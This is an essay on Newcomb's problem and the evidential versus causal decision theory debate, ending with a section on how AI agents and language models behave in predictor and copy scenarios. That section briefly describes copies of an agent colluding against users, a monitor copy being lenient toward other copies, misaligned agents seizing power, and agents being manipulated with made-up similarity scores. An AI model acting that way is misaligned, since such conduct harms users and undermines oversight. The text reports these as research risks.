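Lewis did not expect his reply to convince evidentialists. He called the exchange a standoff because they can consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward irrational choices. He proved that such rewards are impossible by their standard of rationality.

Suppose the predictor announces a new policy. He will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice with the lower news value, and if the two choices are tied he will leave nothing. Let *a* be the probability of the million if you take one box, and *b* its probability if you take both. One-boxing has the higher news value when *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

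- If *a* is less than *b* + 0.001, one-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor rewards it. But then *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If *a* equals *b* + 0.001, the choices are tied and the predictor never leaves the million. But then *a* and *b* are both zero, so they can't differ by 0.001.
- If *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor rewards it. But then *b* is close to 1 and *a* is close to 0, which is again a contradiction.

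Announcing a big enough reward for a choice makes that choice good news, and therefore rational by the evidential standard. So the predictor could reward evidentially irrational choices only by surprise. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem knew his policy, so they can't claim that the reward surprised them. This proof depends only on how news value works, so it gives causalists no reason to adopt news value as their standard.

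### Transparent boxes and baseball bets

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. You can see whether the million is there, so your choice gives you no evidence about it, and evidentialists and causalists alike take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves them only the thousand. People who would take one box even when they can see inside both, as functional decision theory recommends, usually find the million. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) concludes that evidentialists' winnings in the original problem do not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalize.

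In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which evidentialists seem to do worse than causalists. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game you must bet on one team, but first a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

| | You hear that your bet will win | You hear that your bet will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

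Whatever you hear, betting on the Red Sox has the higher news value. But the Red Sox win only one game in ten, so an evidentialist, who always bets on them, averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. A causalist who still thinks the Yankees are 90% likely to win will bet on them and average 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

Ahmed and Price call the example "subtly incoherent". Wells, who rejects evidential decision theory, agrees that the example fails, because it mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, an evidentialist also prefers to bet on the Yankees. Afterward, people who know they will win their bet win more by betting on the Red Sox, and people who know they will lose their bet lose less. The evidentialist never chooses a bet that she expects, at the time, to do worse.

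Wells also doubts that a causalist would always bet on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose her bet and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should expect the Yankees to lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. She gains $0.70 on average only if she has no opinion about how she will bet.

Ahmed's general answer to both cases is that the argument concerns what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty box cannot foresee a million from either choice, so she isn't turning down a foreseeably better option by taking both boxes.

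Schwarz, in a post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, objects that this standard already assumes evidential decision theory. Ahmed compares people who have the same information, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box, and among them two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Defenders of functional decision theory group people who see a full box with people who see an empty one, so they can claim that their theory wins the most when the boxes are transparent. Ahmed complains that nobody can justify Schwarz's grouping without begging the question. Schwarz accepts this, but says it is just as true of Ahmed's.

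Greene treats the disagreement as one about experimental design. If you vary only the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing pays more whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If you let the prediction vary with the act except when the player already knows the prediction, one-boxing pays more with an opaque box and two-boxing pays more with transparent ones. If you vary the decision theory that people follow, those who follow theories that recommend one-boxing win more in both versions. All sides can agree on these results, so the winnings alone can't show which experiment measures rationality.

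### Binding yourself in advance

Causalists agree that being a one-boxer is advantageous before the prediction. If you could commit to taking one box then, you would cause the predictor to leave the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, this commitment has a causal expected utility of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for a commitment to take both boxes.

Weirich notes that causalists generally accept this but still consider one-boxing irrational. Once the predictor has filled the box, the commitment has had its effect, and a player who is still free to break it would gain $1,000 by doing so. To infer that one-boxing is rational from the fact that committing to it was, one needs a further principle, such as that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is beneficial to have. Evidentialists can't easily adopt that principle, because it would also favor leaving the $1,000 when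 both boxes are transparent.

Evidentialists have reasons of their own to restrict themselves. Wells describes a version in which you can look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. At any lower fee, she ends up richer on average than a causalist, who looks and takes both.

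### Wells's equal-opportunity case

Wells then removed the predictor's influence over the money. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A 99% reliable predictor has predicted which you will do and set a light. If the box holds the check and he expected you to take it for free, he turned the light on. If it holds the invoice and he expected you to pay, he left the light off. Otherwise he tossed another coin to set the light. You can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

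| What you know about the light | News value of paying for the box | News value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| You have not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| It is on | about $2,900 | about $2,700 |
| It is off | about −$3,700 | about −$3,900 |

Once you have seen the light, paying seems attractive because paying is now evidence about what the box holds. If the light is on and the predictor expected you to pay, the box must hold the check. An evidentialist foresees that she will pay $3,000 if she looks, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing an average of $1,000 a round. A causalist looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains an average of $1,000 a round. The coin gives both the same chance of finding the check, so Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because she chooses badly.

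An evidentialist who could bind herself to both choices at the outset would look and then take the box for free, and would do as well as the causalist. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better. Ahmed objects, in Weatherson's summary, that the two start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will follow later and only the evidentialist must expect to pay $3,000. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers expect an empty box and one-boxers a full one. If this kind of difference in evidence makes the comparison unfair, the original taunt is unfair too.

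Weatherson adds a game in which this difference plays no part. You see a fair coin land and announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted your strategy then guesses how the coin landed. Every theory recommends "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says "Down", because people who do so get 44 units while people who say "Up" average 34. But the demon can then infer from her announcement how the coin landed, and over both outcomes she averages 42. A follower of Gallow's causal theory always says "Up", so the demon can't infer how the coin landed, and she averages 127.

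Most of that advantage comes from a prize of 400 that is available only after heads. If the prize were below 60, the evidentialist would have the higher average, even though the one situation where the two choose differently would be unchanged. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Ahmed could still say that "Down" foreseeably pays more on the evidence available after tails, but Schwarz considers that standard circular.

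### Betting on the Past

Ahmed has another argument that does not depend on average winnings. In Betting on the Past, Alice must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Alice is confident that her choice is free and that the past and the laws of nature determine it. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, so an evidentialist takes Bet 2.

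A causalist reasons that Alice cannot affect the past, so P has the same probability, *p*, whichever bet she takes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out the calculation:

U(Bet 1) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

U(Bet 2) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is, so the causalist takes it and is sure to lose a dollar.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed explains why the causal calculation gives weight to a $10 prize that Alice knows she can't win. To work out what would happen if she took Bet 1, causalists imagine a world with the same past as ours in which she takes it. If the past actually determines that she takes Bet 2, the imagined world must contain a small violation of the laws of nature. Ahmed therefore regards Bet 1 as a bet that the laws of nature will fail, even though Alice is certain that they won't.

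He reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that their theory does not really recommend Bet 1. Newcomb's problem has never produced such agreement. It also requires belief in an extraordinary predictor, whereas Alice only has to believe in determinism. Ahmed constructs a similar case without determinism, in which the laws make her choice strong but imperfect evidence about the past.

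Weirich gives the most direct causalist answer, which is that taking Bet 1 shows that P is false, but Bet 2 would then have lost Alice $10 instead of $1. Lewis accepts the same reasoning when he takes both boxes from an infallible predictor. The answer is consistent, but the past and the laws of nature together rule out the $10 loss that Alice supposedly avoids.

Joyce argues that if the past and the laws settle what Alice does, she has no real choice, so she should deliberate on the assumption that they don't, which makes Bet 1 better. Kment objects with a case in which someone who is almost certain of determinism can bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to favor betting against determinism, which is hard to accept.

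Kment's own solution is to use news value to the extent that you think facts beyond your influence determine your choice, and causal expected utility to the extent that you think they don't. On this hybrid rule, Alice should take Bet 2, but a player in Newcomb's problem should take one box if she is certain of determinism and both if she is certain that her choice is undetermined. Kment accepts that the options' values can jump when a very likely choice becomes certain. If the past makes your choice 99.99% likely, you should still take both boxes, but if it makes your choice certain, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing.

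### Causation from the chooser's point of view

Price questions the assumption that the player's choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box. He proposes that B causally depends on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as evidence about B. If taking one box is evidence of the million *from the player's own point of view*, the million causally depends on her choice under this definition, and causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

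Price models the proposal on Lewis's view of objective chance. Lewis held that your confidence that a coin will land heads should normally match the chance of heads, but that you should follow a reliable crystal ball if you have one. Price imagines that a fair coin, tossed tonight, will decide whether the opaque box holds the million tomorrow. A trustworthy crystal ball shows that the million will be in the box for 99% of one-boxers and missing for 99% of two-boxers. Lewis's rule about crystal balls seems to support taking one box, while his decision theory supports taking both. Lewis set aside choices involving foreknowledge of chance events, saying he had "no firm views" on them.

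Price relies on the tickle defense to avoid concluding that smokers could rid themselves of Fisher's gene by quitting. On this defense, if a smoker knows her own desires, whether she has the gene doesn't depend evidentially or causally on whether she smokes.

Price may seem to have merely changed the meaning of "cause". In Betting on the Past, Ahmed considers a similar theory as a defense of causalism. The theory would make P depend on Alice's choice, so causalists could take Bet 2. But if determinism is true, the theory would also make every human action a cause of the past events that determined that action. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation.

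Price lets people keep the ordinary concept of causation if they accept that rational choice follows the evidence when causal and evidential considerations favor different choices. He recommends one-boxing whether or not they keep that concept, so his way of reconciling causal and evidential decision theory requires causalists to give up two-boxing.

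## What the dispute means for AI agents

Few people will ever face a reliable predictor of their choices, but a computer program easily can. Anyone who has a program's code can run it on a given input to see what it does, or run thousands of copies at once. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* adds that one can train a second system to predict a language model's answers from its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Researchers call such agents embedded, because they are part of the world they reason about and other parts of that world can model them.

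Others can predict an agent's behavior without access to its code. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose that in a trial the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The results will probably favor careful driving. But if a fleet of careful cars is then deployed, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of them, and careful driving will be slower and less safe than the trial suggested. The drivers are responding to the car's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation, as well as to what it does at that moment.

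AI agents also interact with copies of themselves. Users tend to choose from the same few leading models, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, so two agents bargaining with each other may run on the same model. The copies may still choose differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

### Which theory a designer would build in

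Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suits programs especially well because a program's decision procedure can actually run in several copies or in a predictor's simulation.

| Situation | EDT agent | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
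| Fisher's smoking gene | Quits, unless the tickle defense works | Smokes | Smokes |
| Both boxes transparent, million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

A designer who accepts causal decision theory (CDT) may not want to build a CDT agent. If the predictor will read the finished code, writing code that takes one box causes the million to be in the opaque box, just as an early commitment would. This reasoning fails if the prediction was made before the agent was designed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the human equivalent, in which the predictor relied on your DNA at birth and CDT recommends two-boxing at any later point.

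Neal and others argue that a CDT agent should take one box if it might be the predictor's simulation. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. A predictor with 75% accuracy might simulate the agent only half the time and otherwise decide at random whether to fill the box. Under an approach called thirding, the agent then gives itself a one-in-three chance of being the simulation, and one-boxing is still worth about $332,700 more. The method can be extended to many predictors that don't run simulations, but it fails in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the prediction jump.

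Cooperation between copies is useful when it stops them from undercutting or sabotaging one another. If a company runs many CDT agents, they may fight over resources and weaken the company's internal security. But Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might also collude against their users or third parties. If one copy monitors another, a designer may prefer that the monitor not treat its own leniency as evidence that other copies will be lenient too. For the same reason, some ways of seizing power might be harder for a group of misaligned CDT agents.

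Choosing a decision theory for an agent may not be enough to determine how it behaves. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximize a score from an overseer. Such an agent's behavior depends on both the theory it uses to pursue a high score and the theory the overseer uses to work out what each act deserves.

### What trial and error teaches

In reinforcement learning, a program tries various acts, receives numerical rewards and comes to favor the acts that earned more. A simple learner averages the rewards that followed each act, usually picks the act with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other.

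If this learner plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor who foresees each act with 99% accuracy, its average payoffs approach $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so it learns to take one box. These averages are Jeffrey's news values for the two acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners settled on the act with the highest expected reward in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

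Now suppose the predictor knows only the learner's policy. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, whatever the learner happens to do this time. The averages become

one box: *p* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Each time the learner explores by taking both boxes, it earns $1,000 more on average than if it had taken one. It therefore takes both more often, *p* falls, and the average payoffs of both choices fall with it. It ends up taking both boxes nearly every time and earning about $1,000 a round, although always taking one box would have earned $1,000,000. These averages match the causal formula, with *p* in place of *q*, even though nobody programmed the learner to reason about causes.

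Bell and colleagues consider this version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomize its acts while its code reveals the probabilities. They proved that if a learner of this kind keeps exploring, learns to estimate its rewards accurately and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it still takes is the best available given the policy. Always taking one box fails this test. A learner that stops exploring early can remain a one-boxer, since it may never discover that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000.

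In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently has the higher average reward can't do this, so it never settles. Learners that choose more randomly when the averages are close usually settled on the best policy in experiments with a similar problem, if they reduced their randomness slowly.

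One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does so, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for uncertainty that can't reasonably be given probabilities, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one once the predictor's accuracy passed 55%, which is where one-boxing starts to pay more on average.

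Aryal and colleagues say their agent takes one box for the right reason, unlike an evidential agent. But Jeffrey's formula gives the same 55% threshold for these payoffs, so the test doesn't distinguish their agent from an evidential one. The agent also knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it avoided the learning problem that Bell and colleagues identified. Because it planned for the worst, the agent did worse in another test, where 99% of worlds were safe. Its median shortfall from the best possible reward was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian learner.

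### Training Kimi against its copies

Language models usually learn by a different method, which makes a model more likely to give answers that scored above average. In August 2026, researchers used this method on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to see whether training could change its views on decision theory. They wrote 32 prompts, each a disguised prisoner's dilemma against another instance of Kimi with the same weights and prompt. In one, two market stalls decide whether to cut their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends only on whether the haikus mention a river. Kimi's points were usually as follows, though some prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator.

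| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15, then reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8. Defection therefore becomes more common, even though everyone would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Training converged after 70 steps.

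Kimi then became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On 130 multiple-choice questions about attitudes to decision theory, it switched 24 answers from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 7 involved a predictor, so the change extended beyond the kind of problem Kimi had trained on.

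Defecting wasn't always a mistake by evidential standards. If Kimi knew exactly how often it cooperates, its choice on one occasion would give it no further evidence about its copy, and EDT would recommend defecting. If it thought every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% equally likely, the probability that its copy cooperates would be two-thirds given that Kimi cooperates and one-third given that it defects. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then have a news value of 1/3 and defecting 2/3. EDT favors cooperation only if Kimi's choice is stronger evidence of its copy's choice than in this case.

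The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. Developers are unlikely to train their models on such plain prisoner's dilemmas. Training on more varied work with other agents might push a model toward CDT more weakly, but there could be far more of it. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect with further training.

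### What current models say

The attitude questions come from DTBench, a set of 537 handcrafted questions about predictors, copies and similar situations. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the score for random guessing on them at 40%. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% correctly. The attitude questions have no correct answers and are usually scored by the percentage of answers that agree with EDT.

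More capable models tend to reject CDT more often. Among Anthropic's models, the correlation between the capability score and the attitude score is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It is 0.55 among OpenAI's models and about 0.8 across all companies. General capability still predicted a model's attitudes after researchers accounted for how well it understood each scenario. This counts against the explanation that all models lean equally toward EDT and the better ones are just better at working out what it recommends.

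That doesn't mean better reasoning leads to one-boxing. Release date predicts the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models just as well as capability does, so anything that changed steadily in the company's training could be responsible. Models also learn from online discussions, including those on LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* cites a 2013 survey in which 63% of LessWrong users favored one box and 7% favored two.

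A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models and found 84% support for EDT. But the models answered 93.8% of questions about EDT correctly and only 48.7% of those about CDT, so some of them may have rejected CDT because they didn't understand it. Fable 5's near-perfect score makes this explanation less plausible for the strongest models.

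A high attitude score hardly distinguishes EDT from FDT, because most of the questions concern predictors and copies, where the two theories agree. When researchers asked directly which theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. The smoking question based on Fisher's gene separates the theories better. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, seven models took one box. Six of them also chose to smoke, and the seventh would not answer the smoking question. Taking one box and smoking fits FDT, but also an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defense.

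When the same test lowered the million to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The post suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle. But with a 99% accurate predictor, the news values are about $991 for one box and $1,010 for two, so EDT recommends switching. Grok calculated nearly the same figures and still took one box, which suggests it was repeating a familiar answer.

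The wording of a prompt can also change a model's choice. In another informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Some DTBench attitude questions are poor measures of attitude, according to a comment in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce a CDT-like agent. Claude Opus 4.7 said no four times out of four, which counts as a causal answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also say no.

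### Whether models act on it

Kundu and colleagues tested behavior more directly by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The experimenters then gave each model a score from 0 to 100% for how similar the other player was to it. Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, models increasingly argued that similar players would make the same choice, while still aiming to maximize their own points.

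The others didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the score was 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score. Several of the nine are small, cheap models, so their behavior may not match that of the stronger models that reject CDT most consistently on DTBench.

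Even the cooperative models weren't reliably weighing evidence. An evidentialist should care about a similarity score only if it helps predict the other player's choice. Yet the models behaved much the same whether the score supposedly came from answers about moral dilemmas, personality tests or Newcomb-like problems. When the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents by giving them made-up scores.
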